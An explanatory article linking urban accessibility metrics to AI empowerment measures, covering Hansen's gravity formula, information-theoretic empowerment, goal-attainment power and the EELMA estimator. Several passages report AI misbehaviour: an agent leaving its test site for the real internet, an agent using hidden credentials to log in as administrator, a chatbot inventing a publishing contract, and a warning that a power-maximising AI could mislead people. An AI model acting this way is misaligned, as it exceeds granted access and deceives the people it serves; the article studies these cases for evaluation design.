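# Measuring whether AI expands what people can do: lessons from urban accessibility metrics

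## Background: how cities and AI researchers score opportunity

In transport planning, accessibility is the potential to reach opportunities such as jobs, shops and clinics. The term does not refer here to access for disabled people. Planners have measured accessibility since the 1950s, usually by adding up the opportunities around a neighbourhood and giving distant ones less weight, or none. Over the past decade, AI researchers have developed a similar measure of how many outcomes a person can bring about with an AI system's help. They mostly call it empowerment or power, and some now train assistants to increase it.

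Urban accessibility metrics grew out of traffic studies and the AI measures out of information theory, but their formulas are closely related. The long debate among planners over accessibility is therefore useful to anyone who has to build or judge an AI evaluation of this kind.

### Mobility and accessibility

Mobility is the movement people actually make, such as the trips they take, the miles they drive and the minutes they spend on the road. Accessibility is the potential for that movement, and Miller's 2018 editorial *Accessibility* describes mobility as the realisation of that potential. People with poor access can record much more mobility than people with good access. A woman who drives fifty minutes to the nearest hospital adds a long trip to the mobility statistics, while her cousin who lives across the street from it adds almost nothing, despite having better access.

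Low mobility is just as hard to interpret. Miller (2020), in *Measuring Accessibility*, points out that disadvantaged groups often travel little because poor accessibility makes travel difficult, and that their root problem is a lack of access to work, schools, health care and healthy food. Most transport planning is still based on mobility. According to Miller, planners almost always measure the benefits of new infrastructure by the travel time it saves.

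Counts of messages sent, suggestions accepted or tasks completed with AI products measure use, as mobility metrics do for travel. Heavy use may mean that an assistant lets people do things they could not do before, or that a benefits office, for example, has made its forms so difficult that nobody can complete them alone. Distinguishing these cases requires estimating what a person could do with and without the assistant, which is a question about accessibility.

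### Hansen's measure

Walter Hansen's 1959 journal article "How Accessibility Shapes Land Use" gave accessibility its standard mathematical form. His MIT thesis, *Accessibility and Residential Growth* (Hansen, 1959), which has much the same wording, reviewed the indices then in use. Some measured a district's distance from the city centre. Another added up the person-miles needed to gather the whole population in one zone. Hansen wanted to capture both how much there was to reach and how easily people could reach it, and defined accessibility as the "potential of opportunities for interaction".

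Hansen built on J. Q. Stewart's "potential of population", which divides the number of people in an area by the distance to them. He replaced people with any activity of interest, allowed distance to be measured in miles, minutes or money, and raised it to a power taken from travel data. A zone's accessibility to jobs is the sum of S/T^x over all employment areas, where S is the number of jobs in an area, T the travel time and x the exponent. For Washington, D.C., he used exponents of 2.20 for jobs, 2.35 for social contacts and 3.00 for shopping. The exponent is higher for shopping because people will travel farther to work than to buy aspirin, to use Hansen's example. Doubling the travel time cuts a job's weight to about 22 per cent of its original value and a shop's to 12.5 per cent.

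Hansen tested the measure by comparing the scores of 70 areas around Washington with their residential growth between 1948 and 1955. He found an association, but acknowledged that a model using only accessibility and vacant land did not forecast growth reliably enough for practical use. He did not test whether residents of high-scoring areas lived any better.

### Two formulas and three workplaces

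Planners now write Hansen's idea in a general form:

A_i = Σ_j O_j f(c_ij)

A_i is the accessibility of place i, O_j is the number of opportunities at destination j, and c_ij is the difficulty of getting from i to j, in minutes or any other unit. The function f converts that difficulty into a weight that shrinks as the difficulty grows. This is called the gravity measure by analogy with Newton's law, because attraction rises with size and falls with distance. The cumulative count is the special case in which f equals 1 up to some limit and 0 beyond it, as both Miller and the textbook chapter *Accessibility measures* explain.

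Suppose a resident's region has three workplaces. The table compares a count of those reachable within 30 minutes with a gravity measure that weights each one by e^(−0.05c), one of several common decay functions.

| Workplace | Jobs | Minutes away | Weight in count | Jobs counted | Gravity weight | Discounted jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 200 | 10 | 1 | 200 | 0.607 | 121 |
| Office park | 500 | 28 | 1 | 500 | 0.247 | 123 |
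| Port | 1,000 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0.174 | 174 |
| Total | 1,700 | | | 700 | | 418 |

The count means that 700 jobs lie within half an hour. The gravity score of 418 is harder to explain. Under this decay function, the 1,700 scattered jobs are worth as much to the resident as 418 jobs that require no travel time. Hansen called this quantity the "effective opportunities", as distinct from the actual ones.

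If roadworks add four minutes to the trip to the office park, the count drops from 700 to 200, while the gravity score falls only from 418 to 396. The gravity score's smoother response is more believable. But *Accessibility measures* also notes that people find the score hard to interpret and that analysts need data on travel behaviour to calibrate the decay.

### Helping without guessing the goal

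A planner who sites a railway station does not know where each passenger will want to go. Designers of AI assistants, by contrast, have usually built systems that infer what the user wants and then help to bring it about. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that people make choices that are poor by their own standards, do not always know their goals, and change them. An assistant that optimises a wrong guess can do harm. They propose leaving the goal open and increasing the person's influence over what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had already formalised assistance in this way, using the spread of outcomes from random action sequences as a practical proxy for that influence.

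The quantity they approximated is older. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". The idea is to treat the world as a communication line, with the agent's actions going in at one end and a later state of the world coming out at the other. Mutual information measures how much the input determines the output:

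I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the later state, or how uncertain it is, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions.

If a person has k actions and each leads with certainty to a different outcome, knowing the action removes all doubt about the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. Empowerment is then the maximum of H(S), which is log2 k bits, reached when the k outcomes are equally likely. Eight such actions give three bits. Two actions with the same result count as one. If the person instead has two buttons that each toss a fair coin, H(S) and H(S | A) are both one bit, so empowerment is zero.

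When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate this in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, with a maze in which an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. From the middle of an open floor, it can reach 25 squares in three steps, which gives an empowerment of 4.6 bits. From a corner it can reach 10, which gives 3.3 bits. The number of reachable squares is what planners would call a cumulative count with a three-step limit. Salge and colleagues offer empowerment as a proxy for being prepared, in the sense that an option can be worth having even when there is no immediate use for it.

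Myers, Ellis and colleagues define effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's current action and a randomly drawn future state, summed over time with later moments discounted. They calculate it under the behaviour that the person and the assistant actually follow, whereas empowerment assumes the best way of choosing actions. They do this partly because a training run supplies samples only of actual behaviour. Someone who faces eight working buttons and always presses the same one has three bits of empowerment and zero effective empowerment. In planners' terms, effective empowerment is somewhat closer to mobility than empowerment is, because it counts only the influence that a person has through their habits.

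In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants built on language models. They trained an assistant to write code that another language model could easily predict and to stop where the programmer faces a real decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample and is evidence about preference. The training signal was also the predictability of text, which is an indirect proxy for a person's influence over the future.

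### Influence and attainment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, more influence helps people get what they want. Over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. This assumption matters a great deal because human goals are few and coarse. As Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) observe in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies.

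They construct a case in which the assumption fails. A person has four possible goals and three time steps, and an assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices per step, 512 possible histories and nine bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. The second interface lets the person attain any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never. That makes only 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits, but every goal is attainable for certain. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer the switches because they score higher.

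A person who cared only about the four goals would ignore the switches, so effective empowerment would correctly be zero there. The measure fails in another case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time, then swap the connections so that each command produces the other goal's result. The person's actions still carry 0.9 bits of information about the outcome, but the chance of getting what they wanted falls from 90 per cent to zero. Real users might well learn the swap after a while, but a score based on mutual information alone would give a designer no reason to fix the wiring.

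### Scoring goals instead of states

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a goal as a set of states of the world in which a person would have what they wanted. Its measure covers the goals a person might have, without estimating which one they hold today. For each goal, it estimates how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it.

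The goal-attainment capability, C, equals 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if the interaction has ended without it. Otherwise, it equals a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, times the expected value of C one step later. So a goal that the person is certain to reach after t steps has C = γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps away has C = 0.81 if the person is certain to reach it, and about 0.65 if the attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

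Individual power then combines the capabilities:

I = log2 Σ_g C_g^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) gives more weight to reliability. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If ζ is 1, two certain goals add up to 2, and so do four goals with a 50% chance each. If ζ is 2, the two certain goals still add up to 2, or one bit, but the four uncertain goals add up to 1, or zero bits. If a person can choose among k goals with certainty and without delay, the measure gives log2 k, the same as empowerment.

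Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. One axiom is that each capability counts independently of the others, which forces a sum over goals. Another is that delaying every goal equally never changes which of two situations scores higher. Together with the preference for reliability, this makes each term a power of C. The logarithm comes from requiring that power in two unconnected parts of life add up. For example, someone with 4 attainable outcomes at work (2 bits) and 8 at home (3 bits) has 32 combinations (5 bits).

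Unlike a plain count of options, C can fall when the menu gets longer, because it depends on a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best menu length for a person who sometimes picks the wrong option. At a moderate setting of their model (a rationality parameter of 3, with ζ = 2), it is about 19 options, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would keep adding more.

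### The same sum in two fields

Heitzig and Potham's formula has the form of the logarithm of the planners' gravity measure. This comparison is ours; they derive their formula from axioms about power, not from transport planning.

| Gravity measure | Heitzig and Potham's measure |
|---|---|
| Place i | The person's current situation |
| Destination j | Goal g |
| Number of opportunities O_j | Number of goals with the same capability (1 for a single goal) |
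| Travel cost c_ij | Steps needed to attain the goal, and the risk of failure |
| Weight f(c_ij) | C_g^ζ |
| Sum A_i | Σ C_g^ζ |
| Logarithm of A_i | I |

The match is exact for goals that involve waiting but no risk. Such a goal has C = γ^t, so its term in the sum is γ^(ζt). This equals e^(−βt) with β = ζ ln(1/γ), the exponential decay in the three-workplace example. If each of the 1,700 jobs is a goal, t is in minutes, ζ = 2, and γ is about 0.975, the sum is again 418 and I is 8.7 bits. If every capability is either 1 or 0, the sum becomes a cumulative count, and the 700 jobs within half an hour give 9.5 bits.

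The logarithm keeps the ranking of situations but changes the size of the gaps between them. Each doubling of opportunities adds one bit, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Transport economists measure benefit with the same kind of logged sum, called the logsum. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into a measure for a whole population, giving extra weight to the people with the least power.

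The two fields differ more in their inputs than in their formulas. A planner can take travel times from a timetable or a road network. Capabilities are counterfactual, because they concern what a person would achieve if they pursued goals they may never have had. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that capabilities cannot be measured from interaction logs, so an evaluator needs a model of the person or an experiment.

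### An earlier borrowing: search engines

Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, adopted accessibility measures well before this. *Accessibility in Information Retrieval* (Azzopardi and Vinay, 2024), written around 2008 and posted in 2024, compares a search query to a bus route and the ranked results to its stops. The further down the list a document appears, the harder it is to reach. To score a document, the paper multiplies the likelihood of each query people might type by a weight for the document's position in the results, then adds up the products. The count version of the measure gives full weight to results above a cutoff, such as the top ten, and none to the rest. The gravity version divides each query's likelihood by the document's position raised to some power.

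Applying accessibility to search changed the measure in two ways. A searcher has no location and can enter any query at any time. The score also rates the destination, measuring how easily searchers can reach a document, whereas Hansen's measures how much a resident can reach. Azzopardi and Vinay also saw that a high score isn't necessarily good, since the most accessible pages in a collection may be spam built to manipulate the ranking.

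### Where the likeness fails

A bus can only take a passenger to the shop, whereas an AI assistant can do the shopping for her. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, a person's capability depends on the AI's behaviour as well as her own, so a goal that the assistant achieves on request counts in full. A claimant who has learned to write an appeal and one who asks an assistant to write it get the same score if the two appeals are equally likely to succeed. This is often appropriate, since both claimants want to win. It is wrong when doing the task oneself is part of the goal, as with a student's essay, or when the person would be helpless if the service went down.

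An evaluator can handle the essay case by defining the goal more strictly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend capability to goals about a whole course of events, so "wrote the essay herself" can be a separate goal from "has an essay". Dependence is harder to address. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as though it had a small probability of turning into a system that acts at random or even works against human power, which would give it a reason to leave people able to cope.

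Some evidence suggests that current systems tend to take over from users. Ellis and colleagues argue that the usual training methods encourage assistants to complete tasks on their own instead of handing control back when an important decision comes up. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) found relatively low scores for the models it tested on criteria related to user agency and cognition. It likewise noted that an assistant can satisfy a request and still displace reasoning that the exchange was meant to preserve. These scores call for some caution because the pass rate on one criterion, intrusion into the user's own planning, was zero, and the researchers want to audit their scoring before attributing that result to the models.

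An assistant can change what a person wants through conversation, while a new railway may do so over years. Heitzig and Potham deliberately leave current wants out of their measure because goals shift and are hard to identify. As a result, an assistant cannot raise its score by talking someone into an easier goal, but its score doesn't fall if it does so. If it persuades a user who hoped to start a business to look for a salaried job, and both goals remain as attainable as before, the score stays the same regardless of how it persuaded them. Effective empowerment depends on behaviour, so it might rise or fall in this case, but for reasons unrelated to whether the user would endorse the change.

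The score can also reward an AI for misleading people. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI built on their measure might mislead people about how others will behave, in situations where accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. They propose a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the AI's model predicts.

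## Deciding what counts as an opportunity

To add up opportunities, planners need a list of things to count and a rule for deciding when two items are different opportunities. Hansen's formula and Heitzig and Potham's both start from a list that has already been chosen. But changing the list can affect the score more than a real change in what people can do.

### Destinations and zones

Hansen scored access to jobs, social contacts and shopping separately. Later planners added schools, clinics, parks and grocers, but jobs remain a common choice, partly because governments publish employment figures by area. A high job score is of little use to a retired resident, though. The unit also matters, because how a supermarket compares with a corner shop depends on whether planners count shops, floor area or products.

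In his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen asked "Choice of what?" and argued that goods and incomes are only means, while freedom concerns what a person can do or be with them. Two people may own identical bicycles but differ greatly in their ability to get around if one of them is disabled. In an AI evaluation, the assistant's ability to draft a complaint is a means, like the bicycle. The list of opportunities should contain what a person could bring about, such as a tenant getting her deposit back.

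Planners also have to decide how finely to divide the map. They usually split a region into zones and treat all the jobs in a zone as if they were at one central point, so the score depends on where the boundaries fall. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The resident with three workplaces can get to the clinic (200 jobs) in 10 minutes, the office park (500 jobs) in 28 minutes and the port (1,000 jobs) in 35 minutes. The table shows what happens if the planner merges zones and assigns all the jobs in each merged zone their average travel time.

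| Zones | Jobs within 30 minutes | Gravity score |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate zones | 700 | 418 |
| Office park and port merged | 200 | 414 |
| All three merged | 1,700 | 379 |

The count ranges from 200 to 1,700 even though no job has moved. The gravity score changes by less than a tenth because it has no sharp cutoff at 30 minutes. Large zones also cause problems at the resident's end of the trip, because a single score covers both people beside the station and people an hour's walk from it.

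Smaller zones reduce the error because jobs have real addresses, and a finer map comes closer to them. A finer list of goals is not necessarily more accurate, because goals have no such locations to match. An evaluator can list "send the landlord a letter" as one goal or as five, one for each tone the letter might take. If the letter is one of four goals that a tenant can attain at once and with certainty, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives 2 bits. Splitting it into five makes eight goals and 3 bits, although the tenant can do nothing new. Redrawing zones does not inflate the total in this way, because it changes only the estimated distance to the region's 1,700 jobs.

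Even with a perfect map, a count of opportunities doesn't measure how varied they are. Ten shops within reach count as ten whether they are all branches of the same convenience store or include a grocer, a chemist and a hardware shop. Ten branches are still more useful than one, since residents can go to another if the nearest is shut, but few residents would call them ten different opportunities.

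### What the theory of counting assumes

Economists have studied how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions, or axioms, for such a ranking:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
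- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change which set offers more freedom.

They also assumed that the ranking is consistent, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They proved that the only way to rank sets of options that meets all these requirements is to count the options in each.

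A traveller's options show why these conditions lead to counting. By the first condition, having only a bus is as good as having only a train. By the third, adding a bicycle to each keeps them equal, so a bus and a bicycle are as good as a train and a bicycle. Repeating the argument makes all pairs equal, then all trios. By the second condition, having a bus and a train is better than having only a bus. Adding a bicycle to both sides makes three options better than two. Larger sets therefore always rank higher, and sets of the same size rank equally. Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle" and did not present this result as an argument for it.

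Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the conditions to find out which of them the result depends on. If adding a second option is allowed to leave freedom unchanged, the only new ranking possible treats all sets as equal. If adding the same option to two sets can also turn a strict ranking into a tie, it becomes possible to use capped counts, which count options up to some number and ignore the rest. As long as all single options are treated as equal, the ranking can't favour a good one over a bad one.

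Many evaluators would like to avoid judging other people's goals, and the theorem shows that doing so commits them to counting options. Foster is fairly sympathetic to counting when nothing else is known about the options. But evaluators usually know something about which goals people care about, and treating all goals as equal is then itself a judgement.

### Bad options and similar ones

Sen rejected the first condition. Costella (2023) explains in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* that Sen held that the extent of a person's freedom depends on the value of the options available. On this view, a person whose only job offer is one she would love doesn't have the same freedom as a person whose only offer is one she would hate. Likewise, a third damp flat doesn't necessarily add to the freedom of someone who can already choose between two.

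Valuing a set only by its best option, as standard economics does, would be the opposite mistake. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite profession is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, she loses nothing when every other profession is closed to her. Most people would say she has lost some freedom, even if she would have become an engineer anyway.

Some economists replied by measuring diversity. *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan, 2012) surveys two such proposals. Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert treated options as points in a space, where a new option adds range only if it lies outside the area that the existing ones span. For someone who can already rent a flat for £600 or £1,000 a month, a similar flat at £800 adds nothing. In later work, Pattanaik and Xu themselves sorted options into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, then counted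 the groups, so the ten convenience stores count as one.

The grouping rule does not meet the third condition, because a red bus adds nothing for a traveller who already has a blue one but adds something for a traveller who has only a train. The rule also requires deciding which options are similar, which can be awkward. If café A is similar to B, and B to C, but A is not similar to C, the three cafés make two groups, and B could go in either.

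Others replied by asking what a reasonable person might want. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it from the set would reduce freedom. One way to identify essential options is to take every preference a reasonable person could hold and keep each option that ranks first under at least one of them. This removes options that no reasonable person would choose, but not duplicates. If ten identical shops tie for first under one of those preferences, all ten count.

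Puppe and Xu's own rule compares two sets of options by pooling them and counting how many of the pool's essential options each set contains. This rule can rank sets in a cycle. Suppose that three poorly stocked pharmacies are all essential unless a good pharmacy is available, in which case none of them is. The three poor pharmacies rank above two bakeries, by three to two. The bakeries rank above the good pharmacy, by two to one. The good pharmacy ranks above the three poor ones, by one to zero. An evaluator who compared AI assistants in pairs could get the same kind of cycle. Judging every option once, against the full list, would prevent it, but the poor pharmacies would then count for nothing even in a town with no good one.

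Reasonable preferences are also hard to identify because, as Costella notes, there is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and deriving such preferences from a person's deeper values requires knowledge that even she may lack. Using people's actual preferences creates a different problem. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but comes to prefer farming after a new government bans medical education. A ranking based on his current preferences would show no loss of freedom, because his favourite option is still available. Costella argues that a ranking can still use actual preferences if it measures how far options let people express themselves, but a simple survey of what users want would miss Bob's loss. Similarly, someone who has been refused a benefit three times may no longer mention it as a goal in such a survey.

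No rule for counting opportunities is likely to satisfy every intuition. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* argues that five plausible conditions cannot all hold. One is that an option adds no value if any rational person would rank it below those already available. Another is that adding an option never reduces value. An evaluator therefore has to give up at least one intuition and should say which.

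### Distinguishable states in AvE

AI researchers have faced the problem of duplicates too. *AvE* measures a person's empowerment by counting only distinguishable future states. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening only B and C.

"Distinguishable" plays the same role here as similarity does in Pattanaik and Xu's later work. In a simple simulation, the designer's map determines what counts as distinguishable. The researchers placed a simulated person on a grid with heavy blocks, sampled 1,000 sequences of moves and counted the distinct final positions of the person and the blocks.

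This method did not work for a game in which people land a spacecraft. Position and speed vary continuously there, so almost every simulated attempt ends in a slightly different state, and counting the states is uninformative. The researchers used the variance of the final states instead. They acknowledged that this is a coarse proxy, which assumes that random disturbances are the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the person's actions. On the grid, where they could compare the two methods, the proxy worked less well. When the person was trapped in a corner, assistance based on the exact count let them reach their goal every time, in 5.2 steps on average. Assistance based on the proxy let them reach it 99 per cent of the time, in an average of 8.8 steps.

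Using variance as a proxy for empowerment also changes what counts as an opportunity. Suppose a person can reach only the two ends of a ten-metre corridor. The variance of their possible positions is 25. If they can stop at every metre mark, they have eleven possible positions, but the variance falls to 10. Empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 3.5, so the two measures rank the situations in opposite orders. Variance is closer to Klemisch-Ahlert's idea of range than to a count. An assistant trained to increase variance could be rewarded more for giving someone two extreme outcomes than many moderate ones.

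### Estimating influence from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied a harder case, in which a language model agent reads and writes ordinary text. Their method, EELMA, estimates the agent's effective empowerment, which is its influence given how it actually behaves. They wanted to evaluate agents without writing goals for them.

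One state can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same square, but a program that compares strings treats them as two outcomes. Suppose an agent presses each of two buttons four times, and both buttons always lead to the same room. If the room's description is worded differently each time, the record contains eight different outcomes, each seen after only one of the buttons. A naive calculation would find that the button fully determines the outcome and give one bit of influence, although the true value is zero.

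EELMA avoids comparing strings. It works in five steps:

1. Let the agent act, and record what it reads and does at each step.
2. Pick a moment from the record, together with the agent's action at that moment and what it read at some later point. Nearer points come up more often than distant ones.
3. Convert the texts into lists of numbers with a pretrained language model, so that different descriptions of the same state end up close together.
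4. Train a network to pick out the true later text from a batch that also contains decoys from other records. Do this once with the current text as the only clue, and once with the action as an extra clue.
5. Subtract the first score from the second, and average the difference over many moments.

The difference estimates how much the action helps to predict what comes later:

log [ P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state) ]

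A moment contributes one bit if knowing the action doubles the probability of what happened next, and nothing if knowing the action leaves that probability unchanged.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text-based games, a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean that EELMA ranked every state correctly. When they reworded the descriptions, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. The gap is large, given that the average values for agents in similar versions of these games were only 0.2 to 0.3 bits.

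Estimates can have a high rank correlation with the true values and still be the wrong size. Some even come out negative, which is impossible for the real quantity, because training uses a limited number of decoys. The games are also tiny, with only 81 possible positions in the puzzle, and nobody can calculate the true value for a real website.

On websites and customer-service tasks, the researchers could only check whether agents with higher scores did better. In three of the four areas of WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, the correlation between score and task reward was 0.83 to 0.94, but the fourth showed no clear relationship. The correlation across all of WebArena was 0.39. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and o3, which are now well behind the best.

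EELMA's failures show why it helps to list which outcomes count as opportunities. In one set of customer-service tasks, the smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. EELMA treated this variety as evidence of influence, so the weaker models scored higher. In WebArena's Reddit tasks, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its attempts. Its score rose because it reached more states, although none of them helped with the task. An evaluator with a written list of goals would not have counted new kinds of error message as opportunities.

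EELMA measures the AI agent's own influence, not the user's. In another test, Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website. When the agent found them and logged in as an administrator, its score rose sharply. The score could be useful for monitoring, since it might reveal an agent gaining access that nobody meant it to have, but it would be a badly misleading measure of what the user can do. An agent that took over a user's account and changed the password could gain influence while the user lost it, and bystanders can lose out too.

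To measure the user's influence, an evaluator would have to use the user's choices as the actions and the state of the user's own affairs as the outcome. Myers, Ellis and colleagues use the human's actions, but doing so for a language-model assistant would require records of many people's choices and their results. Those records are much harder to collect than an agent's logs.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

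An assistant can also produce an outcome without the person doing anything. *AvE* describes a person who wants to go down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could clear the path or carry the person, and the paper accepts that either may be appropriate, depending on the context. Whether a destination counts as an opportunity depends on whether the person decides where they end up. Every room along the hallway is still an opportunity if the robot carries them wherever they ask, but if it always takes them to the dining room, they get there without having had a choice.

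Foster shows that the value of a new option depends on who chooses. If chance picks from a person's options, adding one that is worse than average makes the person worse off on average. If an enemy picks, a new option can only harm the person or make no difference. An AI assistant may also choose differently from the person it serves, even though it is neither chance nor an enemy. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) models such an assistant as a delegate whose objective can diverge from the welfare of the person it acts for.

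If an assistant can buy any of fifty insurance policies but buys the same one whatever the customer asks for, the customer has one opportunity, not fifty. A reasonable test is to vary the instructions and count the outcomes that change with them. This test will leave out some real benefits, such as a refund that an assistant claims without being asked. Such benefits belong in a separate record because the person did not choose them.

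Choices that a person cannot understand are harder to classify. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI can present people with many options while weakening their ability to choose between them. Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent. Neither the contract nor the agent existed, but an evaluator who relied on the chat transcript would have recorded a new opportunity.

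The guard was deceived about the facts, but Ji's argument extends beyond deception to decisions that change a person's life and are hard to reverse, such as choosing a career. An assistant that ranks possible paths can make one look certain when nobody can know how it will turn out. Ji therefore wants evaluations to test whether users can compare alternatives, notice uncertainty, seek help from other people and change course later.

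This philosophical argument does not provide a way to measure these abilities. Applied too strictly, it would also exclude many choices. Patients choose between operations they could not explain, and most would object to being told that they had no real choice. A workable standard is that the person can say how the main consequences differ and what would be hard to undo. An evaluator can ask for less when decisions are small and reversible, such as which restaurant to book.

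### A checklist for the opportunity list

An evaluator should finish the list of goals before running any system. Someone who has seen the results may be tempted to drop goals that every assistant failed and add goals that a favourite assistant handles well.

1. Name the people whose opportunities the score will measure, and set the period within which an outcome has to happen.
2. Describe each entry as a change in a person's life. Leave out features of the assistant and documents that are only a means to something else.
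3. Collect goals from people who have given up on them as well as from current users. Ask what they would have tried to do if they had thought it possible.
4. Write down when two entries are the same. One usable rule is to separate them only if someone in the group would care which one they got.
5. Prepare a coarser and a finer version of the list, and score both. If the assistants change places, the result depends on the wording of the list.
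6. Decide who may strike out options that no reasonable person would want, and keep a record of what they remove. Options that are merely worse than others can stay, with less weight.
7. State what evidence outside the conversation would show that the person can attain the goal, such as a confirmed booking or a letter from the benefits office.
8. For each entry, specify what the person must be able to decide. List automatic benefits separately.
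9. Mark the entries that are serious and hard to reverse. For these, write the questions that will test whether people understand the main differences between their options.
10. Date the list and freeze it. If testing reveals an important goal that is missing, report the score with and without it.

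## Discounting opportunities by the effort they take

After listing the opportunities, evaluators still have to decide how much each one should count. Most people would rather have a job next door than the same job an hour away, and an appeal that takes a claimant ten minutes to write is better than one that takes ten evenings. Planners have to choose between a cumulative count, which gives equal weight to every opportunity within a fixed limit, and gradual decay, which gives opportunities less weight the more effort they take to reach.

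### Miller's objections to a time limit

Miller accepts that counting the opportunities within a time limit is easy to calculate and understand, but raises three objections. One is that the count treats all trips inside the limit as equally good. With a 30-minute limit, a neighbourhood whose shops are all exactly 30 minutes away scores the same as one with as many shops 5 to 10 minutes away.

A count also treats everything outside the limit as worthless. A 30-minute limit includes shops 29.9 minutes away but excludes shops 30.1 minutes away, although few residents would notice the 12-second difference.

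Miller's last objection is that the limit is arbitrary. Planners commonly use 30, 40 or 45 minutes, and he argues that neither theory nor data can establish which is right. He cites work with Xi and Saxe showing that changing the limit can reorder neighbourhoods in the ranking. This worries him most, because accessibility scores are mainly useful for ranking places.

The choice of travel-time limit can even change who appears to benefit from a project. Suppose a new bus line cuts the trip to 50,000 city-centre jobs from 80 minutes to 55 for a poor outer district and from 40 minutes to 25 for a rich inner one.

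| Measure | Jobs gained, outer district | Jobs gained, inner district |
|---|---|---|
| Count within 30 minutes | 0 | 50,000 |
| Count within 60 minutes | 50,000 | 0 |
| Count within 90 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual decay, e^(−0.0185t) | 6,700 | 7,600 |

The same bus line appears to benefit the rich district more, the poor district more or neither, depending on where the limit is set. If opportunities are instead discounted gradually as the effort to reach them rises, both districts gain a similar amount.

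A sharp limit also magnifies errors in the travel times. *National-Scale Multimodal Accessibility Fields from Open Geospatial Data* (Zacher, Stille-Hönig and Lienkamp, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Higgins and colleagues gave standard routing programs the same starting points and destinations and got different travel times. The differences clustered in particular areas, so they would not average out. In their own maps of Germany, Zacher and colleagues are more cautious about public transport than about walking, cycling and driving, because the public transport results depend on assumptions about waiting and changing. A planner should therefore report which program and settings produced the travel times.

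### Three shapes of decay

Gradual decay avoids the sudden drop at the limit, but the planner has to choose the shape of the curve. The table compares three common curves. The rates in the exponential and logistic columns come from a study of Montreal commuters, described below. The 45-minute midpoint of the logistic curve and the 10-minute starting point of the inverse-power curve are assumptions for illustration.

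| Minutes away | Exponential, e^(−0.0185t) | Inverse power, (10/t)² | Logistic, 1/(1 + (t/45)^4.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 45 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Under exponential decay, every extra minute removes the same percentage of the remaining weight, in this case about 1.8 per cent, so an opportunity loses half its weight every 37 minutes. Under inverse-power decay, which Hansen used, every doubling of the travel time divides the weight by the same number. The weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later. The weight also becomes infinite at zero minutes, so planners need to set a minimum travel time.

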